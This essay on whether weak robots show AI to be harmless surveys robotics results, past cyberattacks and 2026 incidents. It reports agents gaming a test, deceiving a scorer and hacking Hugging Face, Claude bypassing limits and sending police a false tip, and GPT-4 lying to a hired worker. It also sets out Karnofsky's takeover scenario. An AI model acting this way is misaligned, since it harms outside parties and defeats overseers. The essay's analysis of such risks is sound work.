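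Robot builders mostly leave touch out of training. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson describing the usual method, in which a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to copy the movements. The operator gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and works to a precision of one to three centimeters, which is good enough for folding towels. Figure and Tesla, two American companies that make humanoid robots, have turned to training from video of people doing chores, which doesn't record forces.

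Brooks also disputes the idea that enough data will solve the problem the way it did for speech, images and language. He argues that engineers in those fields first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what matters to people. Speech recognition built on decades of work by telephone companies, which had learned how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Image recognition borrowed its structure from studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

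Weak robots give us no reason to think that language models reason badly. The woman with numb fingertips would have looked like a very poor robot on film, but her intelligence was intact. She understood matches as well as before and changed her approach when the first one failed. Brooks describes LLMs as a surprise because they became fluent without the experience of the physical world that researchers had expected them to need.

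Brooks's diagnosis concerns robots' intelligence as well as their hardware. He suspects that people handle objects by following a plan and using touch to adjust it, whereas robot models learn to go straight from what they sense to what they do. Clara Collier, moderating a debate in *Asterisk* magazine, challenged his claim about touch, pointing out that a robot need not copy the human hand. Self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and laser scanners, and a robot might similarly add infrared sensing to a pressure sensor.

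In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agreed that today's humanoid robots are not very useful yet, but disagreed about whether the problem is their bodies or their brains. Cotra, a researcher at METR, leans toward the brains. Companies can already make thousands of humanoids, and she thinks the robots are held back by their cognitive ability, which she also considers to have been the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, blames the bodies. He thinks their hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, and that their energy use, reliability and repair costs are a second large obstacle. Even a very intelligent robot is not worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

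Lee's best example is Starship, a company he reported on about six years before the debate. Its delivery robots are boxes on wheels, with no hands, that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee guesses that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. A robot can therefore be rare even when it is intelligent enough for its job, which weakens any argument that treats the scarcity of robots as evidence that AI is not intelligent enough.

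A simple way to separate the two explanations is to have a person steer the robot remotely. If the person can get it to do the chore, the body is good enough and the robot's own controller is at fault. People are already trying this with NEO, a household humanoid that an operator controls through a headset. But if bodies were already good enough for most manual work, companies could have remote workers steer robots in warehouses and kitchens all over the world. Such robots are still rare in ordinary jobs, which favors Lee's explanation.

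Cotra's answer is the more helpful one for LeCun, since it locates the problem in the mind. Even so, the evidence is weak as long as bodies might also be to blame. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that today's AI systems have the reasoning skills for a catastrophe and that they lack them. If they lack those skills, robots will very probably be weak, say with a probability of 95%. If they have those skills, robots may well be weak anyway, because of poor hands or missing touch data, say with a probability of 80%. After seeing weak robots, the person should believe that the skills are missing with a probability of

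0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

That is barely more than the 50% they started with. If capable minds almost always led to capable robots, the 80% would be 10%, the result would be about 90%, and LeCun's third step would be strong. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how many obstacles robots face that have nothing to do with reasoning. The more there are, the less evidence weak robots provide about AI's reasoning.

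### Robots in late 2026

Some recent tests allow a more direct comparison because researchers changed the robot's controller or its training. In September, Figure published results for Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its humanoid robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed 9%.

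In November, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026) compared a general-purpose AI model with two leading kinds of specialist model that learn from robot demonstrations. The general-purpose model commanded robot arms directly and adjusted its actions as it worked, without first practicing the tasks.

| Test | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador) | 56% | 9% without data on human behavior |
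| RoboLab-120 benchmark (Bagherieh and colleagues) | 85.6% | 49.2% and 42.9% for specialist models |
| Twelve tasks on three real robots (Bagherieh and colleagues) | 104 of 108 trials, or 96% | Failure rates 15 and 20 times higher for specialist models |

The last comparison implies that both specialist models failed in more than half of the real-world trials, and that the weaker one failed in about three quarters. When the general model had a memory that carried over between attempts, its failure rate on a set of two-armed tasks fell by a further factor of 4.6.

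Both studies support Cotra for the tasks they cover. Success rose sharply when the training or the controller changed, so the robots' hands had not been the limit. The tasks in the November study could presumably be done with a simple gripper, and nobody has shown that a better controller could light a match without a sense of touch. Still, the controller that did best was a general-purpose model, which is a problem for LeCun's claim that LLMs are useless with real signals. If weak robots are evidence that such models lack a world model, this success is evidence that they have at least part of one.

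LeCun can fairly reply that the specialist models have learned something much shallower than physics. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that changes in the camera's viewpoint, or in where the robot and the objects start, usually hurt their performance more than changes in lighting or background. A person can still pick up a cup after tilting their head. Gamble attributes the models' weakness to how companies train them. The best data come from people steering robots, so the supply depends on how many robots and skilled operators a company has, and what a model learns on one robot's arm transfers badly to another. According to 김's *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (2026), AMI researcher Quentin Garrido proposed a remedy in Seoul in October. He would combine a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with a faster model that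 chooses movements, and he cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of tasks.

Figure's jump from 9% to 56% also fits LeCun's view that machines need data about the physical world. But if that explains the jump, the robots lacked data about making beds. That shortage would not stop a model from learning to find flaws in software, because there is plenty of text to train it on.

The supply of robot bodies is growing fast, though counts differ widely. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives Counterpoint's first-half figure as about 22,000, and reports that another firm counted 19,100 and a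 Chinese industry alliance put Chinese makers alone at over 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a different Chinese report that claimed more than 40,000 for the same six months. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) says most humanoids are research or display machines, or are in early use in factories and warehouses. So few of the tens of thousands of existing robots do anything useful in a home.

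Reliability helps explain the gap between good test results and empty kitchens. Suppose a robot does twenty chores a day and succeeds at each with a probability of 96%, the rate in the November trials. If the failures are independent, its chance of a day without a mistake is

0.96^20 ≈ 44%

The robot would break a glass or make a similar mistake on more than half of all days, which few households would accept. Lee recalls that about ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Brooks writes in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* that the key measure for self-driving cars is how often humans have to intervene.

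Home robots have to be reliable because the same household suffers from every failure. An attacker on a computer network can often fail many times and still do harm, as when someone tries to break into twenty-five companies and succeeds at one. Systems that are too unreliable to sell as household appliances can therefore be reliable enough to do harm, although an attack that allows only one attempt, or has many steps that must all work, would require far more reliability.

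LeCun's other example, the lack of a level-five self-driving car, has become weaker evidence. Lee thinks Waymo's technology basically works, and expects manufacturing and regulation to determine how fast it spreads. Brooks, who is skeptical of robot hype, writes that people have come to expect human-level city driving from driverless taxis. LeCun is right that no car can drive itself everywhere, but that is poor evidence that AI can't understand roads. His comparison of learning speeds is stronger. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo needed many years of engineering, which suggests that people have a way of learning that machines lack. But this difference matters less for how dangerous AI is than for how intelligent it is, because engineers can train a system once and then copy it as often as they like.

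### Theorems and software

AI systems without useful bodies have become extremely good at mathematics and software. LeCun said so in Seoul in October, when he contrasted machines that prove theorems with robots that struggle with chores. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told journalists the same day that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. This exception implies that AI does more than replay in those two fields.

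AI's success in mathematical research contradicts the idea that weak robots show AI to be unintelligent. Someone who judged machines' intelligence in 2020 by how well they did housework would have predicted that they would be poor at mathematics in 2026. The success is also hard to explain as mere retrieval, because a new theorem has no existing proof to retrieve. LeCun told Gamble that the true property of intelligence is solving new problems one was not trained to solve, and an original proof appears to meet that standard.

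LeCun told Gamble that coding and mathematics are exceptions because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" in them, so a system that is good with symbols is already good at the subject. According to Nam, he also said that such fields consist of predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. This explanation is plausible, and it may be why AI became good at these fields first. But it also means that machines can reason very well in some fields without sensory experience. The remaining argument is that such fields are few, yet one of them is software, which runs banks, hospitals and power grids.

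Success in mathematics and programming does not establish that AI systems can manipulate people or manage a long secret project, which are skills that matter for other routes to catastrophe. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so a system can make many attempts and learn at once which of them worked. Nobody can check a plan to deceive a government department in that way, so researchers have to test those skills separately. LeCun's doubts about common sense and planning could still turn out to be justified there, but weak robots would not be the evidence for them, because failing to fold laundry is no better a guide to skill at deception than it was to skill at proving theorems.

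LeCun's deeper objection is to how LLMs reason. He regards reasoning as searching a model of the world, trying out possibilities and comparing the results. He told Gamble that LLMs only produce one token after another. He considers chain of thought, in which an LLM writes out intermediate steps before answering, a very inefficient way of forcing it to do something like reasoning. But an inefficient method can still produce an answer, and a company or a government can pay for a great deal of computing.

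LeCun defines a world model in terms of states and actions, not bodies or gravity. A programmer who sees that deleting one line will break the login page is using a world model of a computer program. Software agents that complete tasks which take people a working week must either predict the effects of at least some of their actions or discover them by trial and error. If they predict, they have a world model of software, even if they lack one of the physical world. If they rely on trial and error, LeCun is right that they lack foresight, but they still complete the tasks.

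### Agents that cannot foresee what they do

An agent can safely learn by trial and error in a copy of a program that nobody uses, but on a live system, running a command to find out what it does may delete a hospital's records. LeCun told an audience at Brown in April that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous." In October he extended the point to systems that act in "the real world or the digital world," asking how anyone could be sure, without such predictions, that a system would behave properly or safely.

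This is hard to reconcile with what he told Handelsblatt in March. The first step of his argument was that LLMs are harmless because they are not intelligent, and not intelligent because they lack a world model. In the lecture at Brown, he said that agents built on LLMs might be dangerous because they lack a world model. The same defect can't make a system both harmless and dangerous in the same sense.

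On the most charitable reading, LeCun means two kinds of danger. Taking over the world would require long plans that anticipate how people will react, which a system without foresight couldn't make, whereas a system can cause an accident by failing to anticipate the effects of its actions. His two statements are then consistent, but the reassurance applies only to AI systems that scheme to seize power. It doesn't cover accidents on important networks, or people who use AI systems to do harm, because those people can supply the foresight themselves.

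Accidents are usually smaller than catastrophes, and a defender of LeCun could say that engineers would notice and repair the faults an agent without foresight would cause. That is probably true of most accidents, but it is less reassuring if companies give such agents control of many connected systems at once, because one mistake can then spread before anyone understands it.

LeCun's own answer in the autumn of 2026 was about engineering. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said the agents had done what their makers asked and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. In Seoul he maintained that better safeguards can contain the risk of cyberattacks. They may, but a system that needs a well-built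 sandbox could do damage outside it. The quality of the sandbox depends on computer security, which improves or fails to improve regardless of progress in robotics.

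## Harm done through computer networks

Power grids, pipelines, factories and hospitals are connected to computers, so anyone who takes control of the right computer can cause physical harm remotely. This route to catastrophe seems to need robots less than any other. It is harder to say whether such harm could be catastrophic, and past attacks give skeptics some support.

### Hands and machinery

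An attack over a network has roughly three stages. The attacker gains access to one computer, spreads from it to others, and then uses them to do something such as stop a pump or lock a hospital out of its records.

Gaining access to a computer network usually takes no physical skill, because the network is already on the internet. Some sensitive sites are not connected to it. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009, probably got in on a USB drive that somebody carried inside. An attacker without a body would need a person's help to reach a site like that, but any employee could give it, perhaps without knowing.

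Harmful programs spread through their victims' own computers. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry copied itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days.

A cyberattack can cause physical damage using machinery that the owners installed. In the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz plant, the plant's own motors wrecked the centrifuges. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands over a network.

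| Stage | Physical skill the attacker needs | What does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | None if the target is online; otherwise someone must carry in a device | The network, or an employee's hands |
| Spreading | None | The victims' computers and cables |
| Causing an effect | None | Breakers, pumps, valves and motors that computers already control |

Physical skill matters more to defenders than to attackers. When hackers cut the power in western Ukraine in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The limits of today's robots don't protect a country from such an attack, but skilled workers limit how long the damage lasts.

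### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company without being told to. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, intending to isolate them from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left for one another.

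Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw involved offered no way in, which the test's designers had not realized. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them began leaving messages there. More than 50 agents found the messages within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had joined the exchange by July 13.

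The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to deceive it. One agent took charge and sent out hundreds of assignments. It often assigned a long-running agent to recruit others that had little of their budget left. Wijk and colleagues found that recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on these agents to sacrifice their own chances in risky experiments.

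On July 10 an agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to get records of other ExploitGym runs and learn how the scorer worked, and they seem to have focused more on the scorer than on the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

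Working together without human direction, the agents took about a day and a half to gain access to a well-known technology company and begin spreading through its systems, which are the first two stages of the route. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

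The incident also had clear limits. Somebody had left the login details where anyone could find them. The attack faded on July 12, when many agents' runs ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why so many runs stopped at once. They did not report any sign that the agents tried to damage anything for its own sake.

The evidence calls for some caution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had successfully faked. The messages and the break-in were real, so the central facts are not in much doubt, but the more detailed claims about motive are less certain.

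### Claude on the open internet

The break-in led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests had left the connection open. Claude broke into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

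A much larger search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one model that uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another that attacked a real company's website in four runs. SecurityWeek reported that in the fourth incident, 87% of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of an approved exercise, while only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else.

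In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases from its tests and its own everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
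- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. One case became public in detail. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as someone who might know about the case. The model had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic called the real-world effects of all these cases minimal and considered the cases far less serious than the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic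 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Filling in a police form takes no hacking skill, so these cases are little evidence of how capable the models are. They are evidence about whether a system would use the skill it has, because a model went past limits set for it to finish fairly trivial jobs. That gives some reason to expect that agents with more skill and wider access will sometimes do the same when the stakes are higher.

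### Test scores and real attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill more directly. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network, where taking complete control requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

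The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The simulation does show that a model can link many steps together, as an attacker must do to spread. The results are also eight months old, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

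Professional hackers already use AI. Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and judged that the risk came more from AI speeding up every part of an attack than from AI inventing new attacks. An attacker with few resources can now work faster and attack more targets.

Hackers often don't need new attacks. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory written with agencies from several other countries, lists eight software flaws in connection with a worldwide campaign of data theft. The oldest has been publicly known since 2014. The hackers sought emails and passwords from victims that included organizations in critical American industries.

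### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 the public learned that AI had helped build working attacks on PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that security researchers had found bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not turn them into attacks, so nobody fixed them. A team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, managed to do so in 2026. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade.

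Calif warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and over the following months the largest web hosts received fixes before attackers knew what to look for. The public fix came out on October 21. By the next day Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, had counted millions of attempted attacks. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*), but Japan's banks still went offline.

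By October 26, attacks had worked against researchers' decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The security commentator Adrian Sanabria thought the world had been lucky so far, since the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public attack programs did not seem to work.

Real victims appeared within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on October 29 that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks and another had found a suspected Chinese campaign against servers linked to the US government. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) described that campaign as AI-enabled, with two dozen targets. Even these attackers needed a second flaw to take full control.

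Security specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been an emergency or an overreaction. The quiet outcome doesn't show which it was, because the secret repairs would have prevented damage even if the danger had been severe. Whittaker attributes the outcome to both the repairs and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and says much of the internet remains unrepaired. AI helped the defenders here because the people who found the attack chose to report it, whereas if a criminal group had found it first, repairs would have started only after the damage had begun.

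### How much physical harm cyberattacks have done

None of the AI incidents of 2026 described above damaged machinery or cut off anyone's electricity. Human hackers have done both, and their attacks are the best available guide to how much harm has been done through computer networks so far.

| Attack | Physical effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran, around 2009 | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | Enrichment continued |
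| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | The company shut a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel | Nearly 6 days |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Cut heating to about 600 apartment buildings | About 2 days |

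Deaths from cyberattacks have been few and hard to trace. After an attack on a London blood-testing company in June 2024, hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and a hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death.

The distance from these events to a catastrophe can be estimated by comparing them with a blackout that did kill thousands of people. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and a survey found that households there went an average of 84 days without electricity before the end of the year. The island has about 1.5 million electricity customers. Multiplying customers by hours gives a rough size for each event:

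Western Ukraine: 225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours, at most

Puerto Rico: 1.5 million customers × 84 days × 24 hours ≈ 3 billion customer-hours

The blackout in Puerto Rico was therefore at least 2,000 times larger than the best-known blackout caused by hackers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath led to about 2,975 deaths in six months, about 0.09% of the population. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths.

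The comparison is crude. The storm also wrecked houses and roads, so a blackout alone might kill fewer people. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, and a country that lost its whole grid might wait much longer for help. Still, the comparison suggests that to cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to keep the power off for months across most of a country. That would mean breaking equipment that takes a long time to replace and defeating many separate companies before they can repair the damage.

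There are three plausible reasons why nobody has done this, and they lead to different forecasts.

One possible obstacle to larger attacks on power grids is the amount of skilled labor they take. The hackers who caused the 2015 blackout had been inside the power companies' networks for six months or more, and they attacked only three companies. If labor is the obstacle, AI could remove it fairly soon, since a company can run a thousand agents as easily as ten. The agents at Hugging Face went from finding login details to running commands on the servers in little more than a day. But power companies use far more varied equipment, and mistakes there are harder to undo.

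States with the necessary skill may also not want to cause such harm, because they fear retaliation and often gain more from stealing information than from destroying things, as the campaign in the October advisory suggests. If so, AI would matter mainly by giving the same skill to people who have less to lose, or by pursuing goals of its own.

The physical systems may also be tougher than they look. Safety devices can shut a machine down before it destroys itself, and staff can often operate equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine. Better hacking would do much less to overcome this obstacle, and this is the skeptics' strongest argument. Robots would do little to overcome it either, at least for a remote attacker, so even this argument gives no reason to watch progress in robotics.

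The record of past cyberattacks supports a low estimate of the yearly risk of mass death from them so far, but it is much weaker evidence about future risk, because every past attack needed skilled people to carry it out.

A lasting loss of human control is also a catastrophe, but a count of customer-hours would not measure it. The relevant evidence is whether AI systems can gain and keep control of the computers they run on. During the July incident, the agents obtained administrator access to the software store they had been using to communicate, and they looked for ways to alter the records of their own work. Where the investigators could read the agents' reasons, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. Although this is far from taking control of a company, let alone a society, and most of the agents stopped when their runs ended, the skills involved were digital.

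### Whether the skeptics dispute the skill or only the cause

LeCun, who holds that language models are not intelligent, told Fortune on October 1 that the agents had done as they were asked, in leaky sandboxes. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun also called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

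Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, gave a similar answer in an interview published three days later (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He blamed "bad engineering practices" and compared OpenAI to a chemical company that lets explosions happen to see how bad they can get. He said OpenAI let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He regards the idea that such agents are scheming to destroy humanity as science fiction.

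Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic's four break-ins came from a connection that should have been closed. OpenAI's agents could reach one another because the software store was not designed to keep its users apart. They started looking for ways to cheat because many of their tasks were broken. Sound engineering also seems to help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review that found several misconfigured test environments, but no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software.

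LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked fits the Anthropic break-ins better than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked its agents to exploit particular programs, and the agents recognized that breaking into another company was outside that task. The claim is right in a looser sense, since the agents were pursuing the passing score that the test rewarded. But many people who worry about AI fear agents that pursue a score by means their makers never wanted.

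Neither reply denies that the agents did it. A sandbox can leak only if something inside is able to get out, and Jordan's comparison makes the same concession, because only a dangerous substance can blow up a chemical plant. Both men dispute what caused the incidents and what they imply about the future, but not the agents' competence. This makes LeCun's position awkward, because if systems without intelligence can break into a technology company, then lacking intelligence doesn't make them harmless, at least when they can act through computer networks.

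Their replies attribute the danger to careless engineering, which makes the risk depend on how careful people are this year. If they had argued instead that AI lacks the necessary skill, people could wait for the skill to appear before worrying. If every laboratory adopted good practices tomorrow, the yearly risk from accidents would fall, perhaps by a great deal. Jordan himself expects further episodes.

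Good sandboxes also protect only against accidents, because someone who wants to attack a power grid will not put the AI system in one. The engineering also won't always be done by a few laboratories that critics can shame into improving. Jordan predicts in the same interview that companies will switch from OpenAI and Anthropic to Chinese models they can run themselves. If he is right, thousands of companies will each have to do the careful engineering that, by his own account, OpenAI failed to do.

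One of the three investigators drew a much darker lesson than LeCun or Jordan, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might also be the last. The investigation doesn't establish that it was the last, and the smaller incidents at Anthropic suggest there will be more. But LeCun, Jordan and the investigator are all arguing about sandboxes, incentives and the conduct of AI companies, which could change within months whether or not robot hands improve.

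## Harm in which people do the physical work

Some harms require physical work in a particular place. A saboteur has to enter the building, a poisoner has to handle the poison, and a general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers in the capital. Robots can't do these jobs reliably yet, but people can. If an AI system can get people to act for it, or can give expert help to someone who already wants to do harm, it could contribute to these harms before robots are able to do the work.

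Willing attackers already have a plan and lack only skill, but an AI system that pays, deceives or persuades people to do the physical work could be carrying out a plan of its own.

People already use the internet to pay others to cause physical harm. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl organized the arson on instructions he received over Telegram from contacts in the Russian mercenary group Wagner, who did not have to send anyone to Britain. But the police caught Earl and most of the men he worked with, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

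Skeptics can argue from cases like this that depending on people makes a plan harder to carry out. Accomplices refuse, make mistakes, boast and go to the police. The chance of a leak grows with each new accomplice. If each person who learns of a plan has, say, a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40% for ten people and more than 99% for a hundred. Depending on people should therefore be a strong obstacle to a plan that needs a hundred knowing accomplices, but a weak obstacle to a plan that needs one, or whose helpers don't know what they are doing.

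### A skilled population with only the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He considered what would happen if AI systems worked together to overthrow humanity, and left why they might do so to later essays. He assumed that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, but not that such systems would be cleverer than people.

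The danger in his scenario comes from numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can afterward run many copies on the same machines. Karnofsky relied on estimates by Ajeya Cotra, who put training at about 10^30 operations and running one copy at about 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

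10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^8

That is roughly 300 million workers, more than a thousand times the staff of Google. They could then earn money and rent more machines.

Karnofsky next asks the reader to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours, who live on another planet and try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though these humans couldn't touch anything on Earth. He concludes that a large population of AI systems without bodies should alarm us too.

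Such a population would need somewhere to run that nobody could switch off, and Karnofsky suggests that human allies could provide it. The AI systems could recruit them by deception, by blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat them better after a takeover. The allies would rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only a person's property. From there the AI systems could make money, recruit more people, design weapons and take remote control of military equipment. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions often wait until they can win and then start fighting quickly.

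The thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that nothing without a body can be dangerous. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that the systems would share a goal hostile to people and that strangers on the internet could recruit enough reliable helpers. How many people an AI population would need to keep running is a separate question.

### Objections to the 2036 scenario

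One weakness is that it takes time to turn skilled thinking into power. A new product goes through prototypes, component orders, trials, regulators and customers, and people do much of that work. Three hundred million researchers would have to wait for the same laboratories and factories. The first company to build such a system might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up, less time than many inventions need to reach the market. The AI systems could still raise money against their inventions or trade in financial markets without waiting for a factory.

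The scenario also leaves out management. A trading firm that gained a million employees overnight would not know what to do with most of them. AI systems might manage one another, but somebody would have to work out how.

A third difficulty is how governments would react in 2036. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Even if computing became much cheaper, governments would probably fund and direct such a project, and a rival power might try to steal or sabotage it. Copies of the AI would then be on opposing sides. People have lived together for hundreds of thousands of years and still find it hard to make promises that others believe, so we can't assume that AI systems on opposite sides of a war could do it. Near-identical copies might find it easier. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face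 without any human telling them to cooperate.

Rivalry between states could also make the scenario more plausible. A government afraid of missiles and spies would want its AI systems in hardened sites with their own power supply. These sites would closely resemble the safe headquarters that Karnofsky's AI systems have to obtain by trickery, but people would build them for the AI systems deliberately. The conclusion also doesn't depend on hundreds of millions of copies. A much smaller number, placed inside an army or a ministry, might be enough.

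These objections are mostly about speed and politics. Better robots would help with only one of them, the time it takes to turn ideas into products.

### Agents that hire people

AI systems have been getting people to do tasks for them since at least 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, outside testers checked whether it could gather resources for itself. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the case is better evidence that the model would lie than that it could act on its own.

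In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, and emailed people at the testing company Andon Labs to ask them to restock the shelves. The shop lost money, and at one point Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders in person. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks.

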